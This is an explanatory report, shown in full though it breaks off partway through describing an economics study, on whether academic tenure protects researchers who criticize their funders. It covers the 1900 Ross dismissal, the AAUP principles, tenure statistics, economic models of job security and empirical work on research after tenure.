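# Tenure and job security as protection for researchers who criticize their funders

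## What tenure is and which funders a researcher might criticize

Tenure is an academic appointment without an end date. A university can dismiss a tenured professor only for stated causes, after a hearing, or in a declared emergency such as financial exigency, a genuine financial crisis at the institution. Defenders of tenure justify it chiefly as protection for academic freedom, the freedom to research, publish, teach and speak without punishment by employers, donors or governments. These groups also pay for most research, so tenure often protects professors from their own funders. In the United States, tenure grew partly out of a dispute between a professor and a benefactor at Stanford University in 1900.

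### The dismissal of Edward Ross

David Starr Jordan, Stanford's first president, hired the economist Edward Ross from Cornell in 1893 and rated him the most promising of the younger men in his field. According to Stanford Magazine's *Watch Your Words, Professor* (2015), the trouble began during the 1896 presidential campaign, when Ross spoke for "free silver" at a Democratic event in San Francisco. Free silver was a plan to enlarge the money supply with silver coin, which farmers in debt tended to like and banks and railroads did not. Jane Stanford, the university's surviving founder and the widow of a railroad magnate, asked Jordan to get rid of Ross. Jordan moved him to another chair instead. The appointment letter of March 1897, preserved in FromThePage's *Ross affair notebook*, gave Ross one year, "with the approval of Mrs. Leland Stanford". A memorandum two weeks later added that he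 would leave that August if the university's interests called for it.

In May 1900 Ross told a meeting of organized labor that Asian immigration would lower American living standards, and that it would be better to fire on ships carrying Japanese migrants than to let them land. He also spoke in favor of city-owned street railways. Jane Stanford wrote to Jordan that Ross was "a dangerous man" and should go. Jordan pleaded with her for months, warning in October that "we cannot bring good men here, if they believe their positions insecure." She did not change her mind, and Jordan told Ross that the current academic year would be his last. In November Ross told student reporters that he had been fired.

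People have argued about Jane Stanford's motive ever since. She maintained that Ross had broken the university's rule of political neutrality and, as Stanford Magazine's *Century At Stanford* (2000) records, that she considered him a racist. A committee of alumni accepted the neutrality explanation, but three economists from Columbia, Yale and Brown concluded in February 1901 that she had objected to his opinions on currency, immigration and municipal ownership. Stanford Magazine's *Freedom and the Farm* (2021) puts more weight on immigration than on silver, because the railroad fortune that built the university had depended on Asian labor. Jordan claimed in a written statement that he alone had dismissed Ross and that Ross's opinions had played no part, but his own letters to Jane Stanford make that very hard to believe.

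Ross is an awkward hero for academic freedom, because his immigration speech was ugly and much of what got him into trouble was campaigning that involved no research finding. But nobody charged him with incompetence or neglect, and no panel of colleagues heard his case. His contract ran for a year at a time, so Jordan only had to decline to renew it. As president, Jordan formally held the power to appoint and remove professors, but the benefactor could pressure him to use it.

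Several professors resigned in protest, including the philosopher Arthur Lovejoy. The economist Edwin Seligman of Columbia led the outside inquiry, according to Academe Blog's *The Ross Case* (2014). Both men later helped to found the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), and in 1915 Seligman chaired the committee that wrote its first statement of principles. Lovejoy was a member, as was Richard Ely of Wisconsin. Legislators and business interests had pressed for Ely's dismissal in 1894 because he supported strikes, but his trustees had refused. The committee therefore had his case to consider as well as that of Ross, whose president had given way. Neither man had held a right that would have settled the matter.

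### The argument of 1915 and the bargain of 1940

The AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure* starts from the question of who owns a university. It accepts that a donor may endow a school to spread a doctrine, as long as the school is open about that purpose. But if a university asks the general public for money and respect, its trustees hold it in trust for the public and have no moral right to bind a professor's conscience.

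The committee then argued that scholars serve the public by giving it their own expert conclusions rather than the views of whoever endows or manages the institution. Scholars therefore need to appear independent as well as be independent. If a legislator has reason to suspect that an economist's salary depends on pleasing a benefactor, the economist's advice loses its value to the legislator even when it is honest. On this reasoning, job security does some good even before anyone has tried to silence a scholar.

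This led the committee to its best-known claim, that professors are the "appointees" of the trustees but not, in any proper sense, their employees. It compared them with federal judges. A president appoints a judge but has no control over the judge's later rulings, so nobody holds the president responsible for them. Trustees could likewise tell an angry donor, truthfully, that they were not responsible for a professor's opinions.

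Sitze (2022), in *The Strange, Secret History of Tenure*, traces this comparison to two law professors: Roscoe Pound, who sat on the committee, and John Henry Wigmore, whose text Pound revised. Wigmore wanted to take the comparison literally. He argued that judges enjoy immunity only for official acts, so professors should enjoy it only when they speak within their fields, and in return should stay out of partisan campaigning. Lovejoy replied that a president does not control what judges say off the bench either. Under Wigmore's rule, Ross could have defended his writings on currency, but probably not his appearance for the Democrats. The committee took a position between the two, urging restraint in public speech but declining to confine professors to their specialties.

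The founders of American tenure were mostly not thinking about sponsors who want to suppress a result. Although the 1915 text is often cited in defense of research, the committee divided academic freedom into research, teaching and speech outside the university, and then set research aside because it believed universities almost everywhere already protected it. All five cases that AAUP committees had recently investigated were at least partly about what professors had said or done as citizens. The committee did recognize that money could influence opinion. At private colleges it feared "vested interests" working through trustees and benefactors, sometimes without anyone quite intending it, and at state universities it feared the legislature that voted the budget.

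They demanded permanent posts for professors and associate professors, and for everyone else above the rank of instructor after ten years of service. They also wanted universities to put the grounds for dismissal in writing and give accused teachers a trial before a faculty committee.

American universities built on a version that came a generation later, the AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*. The AAUP negotiated it with the Association of American Colleges, so representatives of the employers agreed to it as well. It names two purposes for tenure: freedom of teaching, research and outside activity, and enough economic security to attract able people to the profession. Sitze points out that the recruitment argument had also been made earlier for judges, by Alexander Hamilton, who argued that good lawyers would not give up lucrative practices for an insecure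 seat on the bench. Tenure can serve the second purpose without the first, since many academics want a permanent job for the same ordinary reasons as anyone else and don't plan to say anything that would offend people.

### How tenure works, and what researchers have instead

A new professor on the tenure track begins with a probationary period, usually five to seven years; the 1940 terms set seven as the maximum. The university then either grants tenure or lets the person go with at least a year's notice. Probationers are supposed to have the same academic freedom as everyone else, but a university can end a probationer's career there simply by denying tenure, and it can be difficult to tell whether it did so on the merits or as a punishment.

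Once a professor has tenure, the university bears the burden of justifying a dismissal. Under the 1940 terms, where the facts are in dispute, it should put its charges in writing and let the accused bring an adviser and answer before every body that judges the case. A faculty committee and the governing board should both consider the case, if possible, and there should be a full record. When the charge is incompetence, other scholars should testify. Unless the offense involves "moral turpitude", the professor should also receive a year's salary. A university in financial exigency can bypass these procedures and cut the posts of people who have done nothing wrong. The AAUP insists that such an emergency be "demonstrably bona fide", because a university could use a false one to remove a critic.

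The AAUP's standards do not bind a university by themselves. Tenure is a contractual right, and it is as strong as the contract and the law behind it. At public institutions, the US Constitution also protects it. In 1972 the Supreme Court treated a tenured post at a public college as a form of property, which the college cannot take away without due process, but a teacher who merely hoped for renewal had no such claim. Legislatures can change the terms of tenure, and several states have recently restricted it.

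Most researchers work under weaker arrangements. A fixed-term post, like Ross's, ends on a set date unless someone chooses to renew it. The employer can let it end without an accusation or a hearing, and may never have to give a reason. At-will employment, the usual arrangement in American companies and nonprofits, has no set end date, and the employer may dismiss someone at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. A researcher under any of these contracts may also be on soft money, which means her salary or research costs come from grants that she or her principal investigator (the researcher who leads the project and holds its grant) must keep winning. Hard money comes from the institution's own budget. A scientist on soft money may have a job title with no end date and still lose her income when a grant runs out.

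### How many academics have tenure

Full-time tenured faculty fell from 39 percent of US academic appointments in 1987 to 24 percent in 2021, according to figures often cited in this debate. Wieland and Jansen (2024) report them in *The Interplay of Power, Incentives, Academic Freedom, and Gender Equity*, using an earlier edition of the AAUP's *Data Snapshot*. The newest breakdown, in Colby's (2025) *Data Snapshot*, puts the share at 23.1 percent in fall 2023, down from 39.1 percent in 1987.

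The two editions use the same measure and the same federal sources. Both count full-time tenured faculty as a share of all faculty, including part-timers, and both leave out medical faculty and treat graduate student employees separately. The 1987 number is an estimate from a sample survey, while the recent ones come from a census of institutions. A drop of about one point in two years is too small to be strong evidence of a trend, but the long decline is real. The AAUP's *Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession Now Available* (2026) still used the fall 2023 data and put tenured and tenure-track faculty together at 31.8 percent.

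Colby reports that the number of full-time tenured professors rose 6 percent, from 256,923 in 2002 to 272,603 in 2023. Over the same years, full-time posts outside the tenure system grew by about 65 percent and part-time posts by 20 percent. Tenured professors became a smaller share of faculty because universities did most of their extra hiring without tenure.

The share of faculty with tenure depends heavily on who is counted. Nearly half of all faculty work part time, many of them teaching a course or two, and few people expect such posts to carry tenure. Colby's counts imply that roughly 45 percent of full-time faculty are tenured. NEA (2026), the teachers' union, found that 41 percent of full-time faculty were neither tenured nor on the tenure track in 2024–25. At the most research-intensive universities, where much of the research that sponsors might object to is done, full-time tenured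 faculty make up 36 percent of all faculty, according to Colby. Job security also varies outside the tenure system. About 85 percent of full-time faculty in this group have renewable contracts of a year or more, while 76 percent of part-time faculty have short contracts with no provision for renewal. These figures cover only colleges and universities, so they exclude researchers in companies, independent institutes and government laboratories.

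### Four kinds of funder, two kinds of risk

In this report, a funder is anyone whose money a researcher depends on. The employer is the most immediate funder and the only one that can dismiss the researcher directly. A scientist at a company, including an AI company, may want to criticize her own employer's products.

A donor to the institution can act against a researcher only through the employer, as Jane Stanford did. She was an extreme case because she was a founder and the appointment letter mentioned her approval. Most donors can only complain to the president and threaten to withhold their next gift. An outside grantmaker, such as a foundation or a company that sponsors a project, has no power over the employment contract but can decline to renew the grant. For a researcher paid from grants, the effect may be the same as dismissal. The 1915 committee worried about trustees, benefactors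 and legislators, and said little about grantmakers. The comparison with judges is weakest here, because a judge does not have to apply for money before deciding a case.

The state is harder to classify because it has several roles. It employs researchers in its own laboratories and can dismiss them. It also awards grants, funds public universities and writes the law that governs their contracts. Legislators who want a particular professor dismissed must usually get the university to do it. In the 1960s, more than twenty state legislatures passed resolutions calling for the dismissal of individual professors, many of whom had opposed the Vietnam War.

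Tenure is the standard American defense against these pressures, though some countries protect academic freedom without it. Universities also defend tenure because it lets people attempt difficult things. These two defenses address different risks. Research risk is the chance that a project fails or goes unnoticed. A chemist who works for five years on a catalyst that never works angers nobody, but she has little to show a promotion committee. Reprisal risk is the chance that someone with power punishes a researcher for a question or a finding. Ross, for example, lost his post because of what he said in public and whom it offended, even though his scholarship was thriving. While trying to save him, Jordan told Jane Stanford that Ross stood head and shoulders above others in his field.

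A project can be low in one of these two risks and high in the other. Counting injuries at a sponsor's factory involves almost no research risk, since the method is routine and sure to produce a number, yet the count may be the most dangerous thing a researcher funded by that sponsor could publish. If professors start more adventurous projects after promotion, that is evidence about their tolerance for failure, but it doesn't show whether any of them would publish the injury count.

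## How job security is supposed to free a researcher to criticize a funder

Defenders of tenure expect it to help get the injury count published. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some true findings displease the people who pay for research.
2. Fear of losing something keeps researchers away from those findings.
3. Dismissal is a large part of the loss they fear.
4. Tenure removes the threat of dismissal.
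5. With the threat gone, more unwelcome findings appear.

True findings displease funders more often in some fields than in others. A toxicologist funded by chemical manufacturers may upset her sponsors with her first experiment, while a number theorist can work for forty years without upsetting one. The number of funders also matters, because a researcher whose result angers a manufacturer can seek money from an insurer or regulator that welcomes it. Tenure protects honest mistakes as well as true findings. Its defenders accept this because they would rather have other scientists find the mistakes than give the sponsor a say.

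A funder that has never retaliated against anyone can still silence researchers who fear it might. Social Science Space's *Take Away Tenure, and Professors Become Sheep*, published in October 2016, describes a workforce without job security as "obedient and cheaper", which makes it attractive to employers. Fear can also lead a researcher to avoid a question from the start, leaving no shelved manuscript for anyone to discover. Job security does not address the other reasons researchers may avoid awkward questions, such as sharing the sponsor's aims, feeling grateful for its support, or finding the question dull.

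Tenure reduces the threat of dismissal but does not entirely remove it, because a university can still dismiss a tenured professor for stated causes or financial exigency. Even a hearing that she expects to win may take a year away from her work.

Job security doesn't necessarily lead researchers to publish more findings that criticize their funders. A professor who can't be fired still needs a reason to publish something that will make enemies. If she never wanted to count the injuries caused by a funder's product, for example, tenure won't make her start.

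The remaining claim is that dismissal is a large part of what researchers could lose by criticizing a funder. This is true of only some researchers, and arithmetic can show which ones.

### Adding up the possible losses

A researcher who weighs the consequences for herself will publish if

$$V > \sum_i p_i L_i$$

Here V is what publication is worth to her, including credit among colleagues, the satisfaction of having told the truth, and the value she places on the public knowing. Each L is a loss that might follow, and each p is the probability that publishing will cause that loss. V and L can both be measured in years of salary. Tenure reduces only the term for dismissal.

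In an invented example, dismissal would cost a researcher eight years' salary, because she would have to leave her profession or start again at a lower rank. Losing a grant would cost her three years' salary, and losing access to a sponsor's data would cost her one.

| Loss | Size (years of salary) | Probability, untenured | Probability, tenured | Expected loss, untenured | Expected loss, tenured |
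|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 8 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Grant | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Data access | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Total for a laboratory scientist** | | | | **1.30** | **0.94** |
| **Total for a theorist with no grant or sponsor's data** | | | | **0.40** | **0.04** |

Tenure cuts the laboratory scientist's expected loss by 28 percent and the theorist's by 90 percent.

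The laboratory scientist and the theorist both gain 0.36 years of salary from tenure, so it changes their decisions over a range of the same width. The laboratory scientist will now publish findings worth between 0.94 and 1.30 years of salary to her, which she would have withheld before, and the theorist will publish those worth between 0.04 and 0.40. With tenure, the theorist will publish almost anything she thinks worth publishing, but the laboratory scientist will still withhold every unwelcome finding worth less than 0.94.

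These results depend on the formula's assumption that a 5 percent chance of losing eight years' salary is no worse than a certain loss of 0.40 years' salary. Most people dread a ruinous loss more than that, so the formula probably understates the value of tenure in this respect. If dread grows with the square of the loss, tenure relieves the laboratory scientist of 54 percent of her burden instead of 28 percent, because dismissal is the largest loss she faces.

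The calculation overstates the benefit of tenure because it assumes that funders don't adapt. A funder who learns that the university cannot dismiss a professor may try harder to block her next grant. If that raised her chance of losing the grant from 20 percent to 32 percent, her expected loss would return to 1.30, the same as without tenure. The arithmetic shows how small a shift would cancel the benefit, but only evidence from real cases can show whether funders behave this way.

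### What the economic models justify

Economists have explained tenure in several ways, mostly without discussing conflicts with funders. Of the three models cited most often in this debate, only one deals even partly with a funder's power over research.

Carmichael (1988), in *Incentives in Academics*, argued that members of a university department will hire the best candidates they can find, as the administration needs them to, only if they have tenure. He explained why, without mathematics, in an essay for the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*. The managers of a sports team can recognize a good young player, so they can hire players themselves and drop anyone who has a bad season. A dean trained in mathematics cannot judge young historians, and has to ask the department's historians to choose. Those historians know that their own research will probably decline with age, and that each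 new generation starts with more knowledge than the last. If the dean could dismiss the weakest members of the department, a historian who hired someone brilliant would put her own job at risk. Tenure removes that risk, so she can safely choose the better candidate.

*Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection Reconsidered*, a 2010 post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, accepts that Carmichael's argument is much stronger than the usual one about academic freedom, but argues that guaranteed contracts of ten years or so would remove most of the problem. In *The Efficiency of Tenure Contracts in Academic Employment*, Cater, Lew and Pivato object that the 1988 model makes research depend on ability alone and holds expected output constant over a career, although Carmichael's essay relies on output falling with age. They also ask why universities have been moving away from tenure if it solves a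 problem so central to them.

Even if Carmichael's model is right, the job security it justifies need not protect a critic. In the model, researchers risk dismissal because a dean wants better ones, not because they have published anything unwelcome. A contract that forbade dismissal for weak research but allowed it for embarrassing a donor would completely solve the hiring problem. Carmichael also considered his analysis consistent with universities closing entire departments in a budget crisis, in which case a critic would lose her job along with her colleagues.

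Carmichael made a separate argument for tenure as protection for dissenters, but there he was worried about pressure from colleagues. He was responding to an earlier essay in Policy Options, in which Hymie Rubenstein argued that tenure stifles creativity. According to Carmichael, Rubenstein wanted tenure abolished so that he could get rid of postmodernists, but if tenure were abolished, they might get rid of him first.

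#### Tolerating failure

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, studied how to reward someone for trying things that will probably fail. In each of his model's two periods, a worker can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method with an unknown one. The new method looks worse at first, but one success with it would make it look better than the conventional one.

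Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the conventional method works half the time and that one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of success to 70 percent. The worker could try the new method first and return to the conventional one if it fails. Over the two periods, this yields more expected successes than using the conventional method both times, as long as the new method starts with at least about a 42 percent chance of success. She accepts a slightly lower chance of success in the first period to learn which method to use in the second.

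An ordinary performance contract discourages exploration because it punishes early failure, which is the most likely result. Manso showed that the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure and rewards later success, so that someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The employer may also have to promise not to dismiss a worker who has failed, even when dismissal would by then be efficient. Manso gave academic tenure as an example. Ederer and Manso later found support for this in a laboratory experiment, where people explored more when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success.

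In Manso's model, the employer always wants the worker to succeed. But with the injury count, the trouble starts when the project succeeds, so tolerating failure doesn't help. Manso's other examples also show the theory's limits. In his summary of it, *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), he listed tenure alongside debtor-friendly bankruptcy laws and golden parachutes, the severance deals companies give departing executives. Those laws and deals protect people whose ventures failed, and have little to do with people who told a backer an unwelcome truth.

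Writers on tenure often fail to distinguish the risk of unsuccessful research from the risk of expressing unpopular views. *Why do we tenure* argues that academic contracts should encourage risk-taking, and counts as risks both working on a problem you may fail to solve and arguing against popular or academic opinion. It then cites Manso on the need to protect people who fail, although his result covers only the first risk. The economist Jeffrey Miron, writing for Econlib, also groups the two when he describes the usual case for tenure as a defense of "risky, innovative, or controversial" topics, a case he finds unpersuasive.

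Protecting researchers from dismissal for weak output helps critics indirectly by removing a pretext for firing them. An employer who wants to get rid of a critic would prefer a respectable reason, and weak output is the obvious one, since most researchers have an unproductive year or two. If the university never dismisses anyone for low output, a sudden interest in the critic's output would look suspicious.

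#### Control over what to study

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) comes closest to addressing the problem of funders, because its model concerns who decides what a scientist works on. In the model, a company's owner makes that decision, while a university commits in advance to letting each scientist decide for herself. This commitment is the model's defining feature of academia.

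Scientists value control over which projects they work on and will accept lower pay to keep it. Let α be the chance that a scientist would have chosen the commercially practical project anyway, and let z be the extra pay she would need to work on a project she likes less. A company always assigns the practical project, so it has to pay her (1 − α)z more than a university would. In return, it gets the practical project in the cases where she would have chosen something else. If the project succeeds with probability p and success is worth V (now the commercial value of the result), the company's extra gain is (1 − α)pV. The company is therefore the better place for the project only if pV is greater than z.

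Aghion and colleagues argue that universities suit early research and companies suit late research, because scientists will accept lower pay in return for the freedom to choose their own work. They take the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. At the last stage, the scientists' salaries are tiny compared with $10 billion, so it makes sense to have an owner who keeps everyone on the job. At the first stage, there may be one chance in a thousand that the other nine will succeed, so a success is worth only about $10 million. Whether a scientist costs $100,000 or $200,000 a year then matters much more, and it may be worth letting her pursue other research to hire her at the lower salary.

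Aghion and colleagues base their claim that scientists accept lower pay for freedom on an earlier study by Scott Stern, who compared the multiple job offers that each new biology PhD had received. Jobs that promised some freedom to pursue one's own research, or encouraged publication, paid less, and Aghion and colleagues put the difference at roughly 20 to 30 percent of salary. This difference measures what scientists will give up for freedom in general, not how much of that sum, if any, they would give up for the freedom to offend someone.

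Aghion and colleagues note that their theory implies a rationale for tenure that differs from Carmichael's. It bears on reprisal risk because it identifies a way to control research without reprisal. The owner in the model wants only one of two types of experiment, so she buys laboratory equipment that can't do the other. An owner who disliked a research question could block it in the same way, without dismissing anyone or mentioning the question. Researchers who control their own agendas are protected from this kind of control when they choose what to ask.

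But the owner in the model directs research toward profit and isn't trying to avoid embarrassment, and nobody punishes a scientist for publishing a result. The model also assumes that the university keeps its promise. In a real university, an outside grantmaker often pays for the equipment, so a tenured scientist may have every right to choose an experiment but lack the equipment to run it.

In one extension of the model, the owner has to spend effort to find out what her scientists are doing. She spends more of it as a project gets closer to paying off, and overrules them more often. Aghion and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why some companies allow a good deal of freedom in early research and less in later work. They don't apply it to unwelcome findings, but it extends naturally to them. A company's researchers would have the least freedom over products close to sale, and a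 damaging discovery about such a product is likely to cost the company the most.

#### Tenure without academic freedom

Universities might also grant tenure for reasons that have nothing to do with freedom. In a model by Cater and colleagues, a professor's research record attracts tuition-paying students long after she published the work. A university should therefore dismiss a beginner who has produced nothing but keep a professor with a good record, even if she never publishes again. It would set a high standard at the start of a career and none afterwards, which is roughly how tenure works.

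If a university protects its professors because their reputations earn money, it has no reason to protect one whose work drives away students or donors. A tenure system is therefore weak evidence that a university will protect a researcher who criticizes a funder. The university's written rules on dismissal matter more than its motives for adopting them.

### Whether secure researchers stop working

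The oldest complaint about tenure is that people who cannot lose their jobs will stop working. *A Small-c Conservative (Lukewarm) Defense of Tenure* (Minding the Campus, 2010) quotes a critic who says incentives are strong early in a career and "very weak" forever after. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people make less effort when a contract protects them from the consequences.

Theories differ on how much tenure weakens the incentive to work. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, describe one view in which tenure works as a screening test. The probationary years identify people who will keep working hard whatever the terms of their contract, and prizes, grants and the respect of other scientists keep them motivated. They found that publication rates held up after tenure in laboratory fields but declined in others, such as mathematics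 and sociology.

In the model of Cater and colleagues, effort falls over a career because a professor near retirement has less time to turn new research into tuition revenue. The university wants that decline, so in this theory it is not a defect of tenure. According to Manso, the threat of dismissal discourages loafing but also pushes people toward conventional methods. Whether it helps or does harm depends on whether a researcher is more tempted to do nothing or to play safe. An employer who doesn't know which temptation is stronger cannot tell from the theory whether to offer job security.

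Protecting critics of funders through tenure also means tolerating some idle professors. A university could try to reduce idleness by reviewing tenured professors and dismissing those who produce too little. But this would restore a pretext for dismissing critics, since somebody has to decide what counts as too little, and a donor could pressure that person. In practice, American universities have set the standard very low. Cater and colleagues report that legal scholars who reviewed the case law found no tenured professor whom a university had dismissed mainly for low research output. This record reflects badly on tenure if its purpose is to motivate research, but it is reassuring to a researcher about to publish the injury count.

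Tenure can also weaken the case for publishing. Before tenure, every good paper counts toward promotion, which adds to V. Afterwards that reward is smaller, so the professor has less to gain from an unwelcome paper as well as less to fear. For most people, the fear probably falls more than the reward. But some untenured researchers must have published an awkward result because they needed the paper, and would have dropped it if they had already been secure.

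### The years before tenure

Researchers get tenure after years of having good reason to be careful. The historian Alan Charles Kors has long argued that the path to tenure encourages timidity, and Minding the Campus adds that someone who has worried for seven years about speaking out is very unlikely to change suddenly afterwards.

Researchers who offend people may never get tenure. This worry is stronger under Carmichael's account of hiring, in which senior colleagues make the decision and a sensible dean will not overrule them. Even if senior professors hold no grudge against a critic of industry, many departments expect candidates to have won grants, so grantmakers who reject a candidate indirectly influence her tenure decision. Rubenstein's essay in Policy Options adds that job protection attracts cautious people, so the candidates may be timid before anyone chooses among them.

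Caution may also become a habit. A researcher who spends her probation on safe questions builds her skills, collaborations and reputation around them. By the time she gets tenure, she may no longer notice the questions she used to avoid.

The prospect of tenure also gives a researcher on probation more to lose. The worked example assumed that dismissal costs her the same before and after tenure. If the prospect of a job for life makes her post worth twelve years' salary rather than eight, her expected loss from dismissal rises from 0.40 to 0.60 years' salary, and the laboratory scientist's total rises from 1.30 to 1.50. Once she has tenure, the total falls to 0.96. Everyone would face 1.30 at a university without tenure, so in this example tenure makes senior researchers bolder but junior ones more afraid.

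These explanations predict different behavior. If probationers are only waiting, they should become more outspoken soon after tenure. If caution has become a habit, any change should be slow. If departments have screened out the troublemakers, there will be little change, and stronger protection for tenured professors would not bring them back.

Defenders of tenure reply that a critic can wait. A typical academic career lasts thirty-five years or more, and the decision on tenure usually comes after six or seven of them. A researcher who keeps quiet until then still has most of her career left to speak freely. Not every researcher has to take the risk, because if a field has some secure members, a junior colleague can take a worrying result to one of them and let the senior person publish it.

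A researcher who waits for tenure before criticizing a funder may wait longer than the tenure track itself, because many researchers hold temporary posts first. Tripodi and colleagues compared professors who had received tenure six to fourteen years after their doctorates. In that time, a dangerous product can leave the market or become standard equipment, and a sponsor can destroy its records or withdraw access to them.

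If a finding in the invented example loses 10 percent of its value each year, it keeps about 48 percent after seven years, when the researchers get tenure. The laboratory scientist has a result worth 1.2 years of salary to her. She does not publish it before tenure because her expected loss is 1.30. After tenure her expected loss is still 0.94, but the result is worth only 0.57, so she never publishes it. The theorist has a result worth 0.3 and also holds it back at first. After tenure it is worth 0.14 against an expected loss of 0.04, so she publishes it seven years late. The laboratory scientist would have published after tenure if her finding had kept its value, or if fewer people had power over her.

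A researcher who waits for tenure before criticizing a funder also assumes that she will get it. If she doesn't, she will have kept quiet for years and may never have a secure post from which to speak.

Even a researcher who waits for tenure before criticizing a funder may protect only herself. A principal investigator in a laboratory usually employs students and postdoctoral researchers on fixed-term posts, and their names go on the paper too. They will soon be applying for jobs and grants, in some cases to the sponsor that the paper annoyed, and a decent supervisor will consider the harm to their careers as well as her own.

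## Whether researchers take more risks after tenure

If tenure changes which questions researchers are willing to ask, their published work should change once they have it. Social scientists have looked for such a change, but they have mostly studied whether tenured researchers take on projects that are more likely to fail, rather than projects that could provoke retaliation. They work from databases of papers and citations, which don't record whether a paper angered a sponsor.

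### Following professors through tenure

Tripodi and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) built what they call the largest database of its kind, starting with staff lists naming 314,141 tenured and tenure-track academics at 393 American universities that grant doctorates. The lists don't include tenure dates, so the team looked for people whose title changed from assistant to associate professor from one year to the next. Not every university awards tenure at that promotion, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), so some people in the study probably have the wrong tenure date.

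The study covers only promotions between 2012 and 2015, so that it could follow each person for five years before and after tenure while largely avoiding the disruption of the pandemic. It leaves out historians, philosophers and art scholars, who often earn tenure with books, and particle physicists, whose publication records are unlike those in other fields. The final sample had 12,611 people in 15 disciplines. All of them received tenure, so the sample excludes anyone who was denied it, whether for weak research or for offending someone.

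On average, professors published more each year until just before tenure. Output then fell in the non-laboratory fields of business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. The timing relative to tenure was much the same whether people got tenure six or fourteen years after their doctorates, so age alone doesn't explain the pattern. Hardly anyone stopped publishing. In the laboratory fields, most people published more per year after tenure than before, partly because the earlier period includes their slow first years.

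Tripodi and colleagues measured the impact of this work by counting "hits", which they defined as papers in the top 5 percent by citations among papers from the same subfield and year. After tenure, hits made up a smaller share of professors' papers, and the number of hits per year generally fell too. Professors also tended to publish their most-cited paper before tenure. To see whether this could be luck, the team shuffled the order of each person's papers a hundred times and checked how often the most-cited one landed in each year. The most-cited paper came before tenure more often in the actual order than in the shuffled ones. Among scientists outside the tenure system, it was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence.

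### New topics and unusual combinations

A project can be new to the researcher or new to science, and Tripodi and colleagues measured both.

For the first, they linked papers by the same professor that cited any of the same sources, with a stronger link the more sources the papers shared. An algorithm then sorted the papers into clusters, which the team treated as topics. This only works for people with enough papers, so they applied it to the 8,963 professors who had published at least five before tenure and five after. About two-thirds of them took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped an old one. Nearly everyone kept at least one earlier topic, so professors were adding to their research rather than starting again.

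It is hard to know whether two-thirds is a lot, because researchers finish projects and begin others throughout their careers, and a similar share might take up a new topic in any five years. The team compared the professors with several groups of people who had similar doctorates: some who had not received tenure, some who had moved to Britain, Germany or France, and some who worked for US government agencies. They also used personnel records from two large universities to compare tenure-track professors with colleagues who were not eligible for tenure. None of these groups had the sharp change in output that professors had around tenure. But the comparisons mainly concern how much people published, so they don't show whether tenure led anyone to a new topic.

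The new topics helped keep output up. When the team counted only papers that continued a pre-tenure topic, output rose and then fell in every discipline, including the laboratory fields. Among the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic, papers on it were more likely to be hits than post-tenure papers on their old topics. But the old topics had produced more hits before tenure than either old or new topics did afterwards. Professors may therefore have changed topics because the old ones were yielding less, so the change doesn't necessarily show that they were more willing to take risks.

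To measure whether work was new to science, Tripodi and colleagues used the journals that a paper cites. Take every possible pair of journals in its list of references. A toxicology paper might cite a toxicology journal and a medical journal, which thousands of other papers also cite together. If it also cites a journal of accounting, the pairing of toxicology and accounting will be rare. Each pair gets a score

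$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

where "observed" is how often papers cite the two journals together, and "expected" is how often they would do so if someone shuffled the citations at random. The standard deviation measures how much that number varies from one shuffle to the next. A negative score means that the pair is rarer than chance. The team called a paper novel if its tenth-percentile score was below zero, which means that about a tenth or more of its pairs were rarer than chance.

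Novel papers became modestly more common after tenure, and professors also tended to publish their most novel paper then. Papers written after tenure were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel than papers the same person had written before tenure in the same subfield. The difference was only 0.7 points when the papers were also in the same journal, which suggests that some of the increase came from publishing in different journals. The analysis covered about 400,000 papers, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance, but both are too small to support Kellogg Insight's description of professors as "much more likely" to do work that is new to science after tenure.

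Tripodi and colleagues call the rise in novelty after tenure correlational. They report no obvious sharp break in novelty at tenure, unlike the break in publication rates. A gradual rise could mean that the caution researchers learned on the tenure track wears off slowly. It could also mean that researchers read more widely as they get older, with or without tenure. The team ruled out a third explanation, that reference lists have become more mixed across all of science, because novelty still rose when they ranked each paper only against others from the same subfield and year.

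An unusual reference list is also an imperfect sign of risk. A biologist who borrows a reliable statistical method from economics may score as novel while taking almost no risk. References might also look ordinary when the risk is large, as when a mathematician spends six years working on a famous conjecture with standard tools.

### Telling risk from reduced effort

Tripodi and colleagues consider more novelty and fewer hits "largely consistent" with riskier research. But professors would also produce fewer hits if they tried less hard. Looking at failures as well as hits helps separate these explanations. Suppose a professor publishes 100 papers under each of three conditions.

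| | Hits | Ordinary papers | Flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Risky projects | 15 | 60 | 25 |
| Safe projects with less effort | 6 | 76 | 18 |

Risky projects produce more hits and more flops than safe ones, while less effort produces more flops but fewer hits. Greater risk-taking therefore doesn't easily explain a fall in hits after tenure, unless the risky projects were so unlikely to succeed that hardly any had done so within five years.

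Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018), in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, examined both the most and least successful papers. The title refers to a baseball batter who tries for a home run at the risk of missing the ball. They listed 2,763 people who had worked in the top 50 American economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014, and found that 2,092 had received tenure. Their main analysis used the 980 whose work they could follow from five years before tenure to ten years after it. They counted papers in 51 leading economics and finance journals and divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors.

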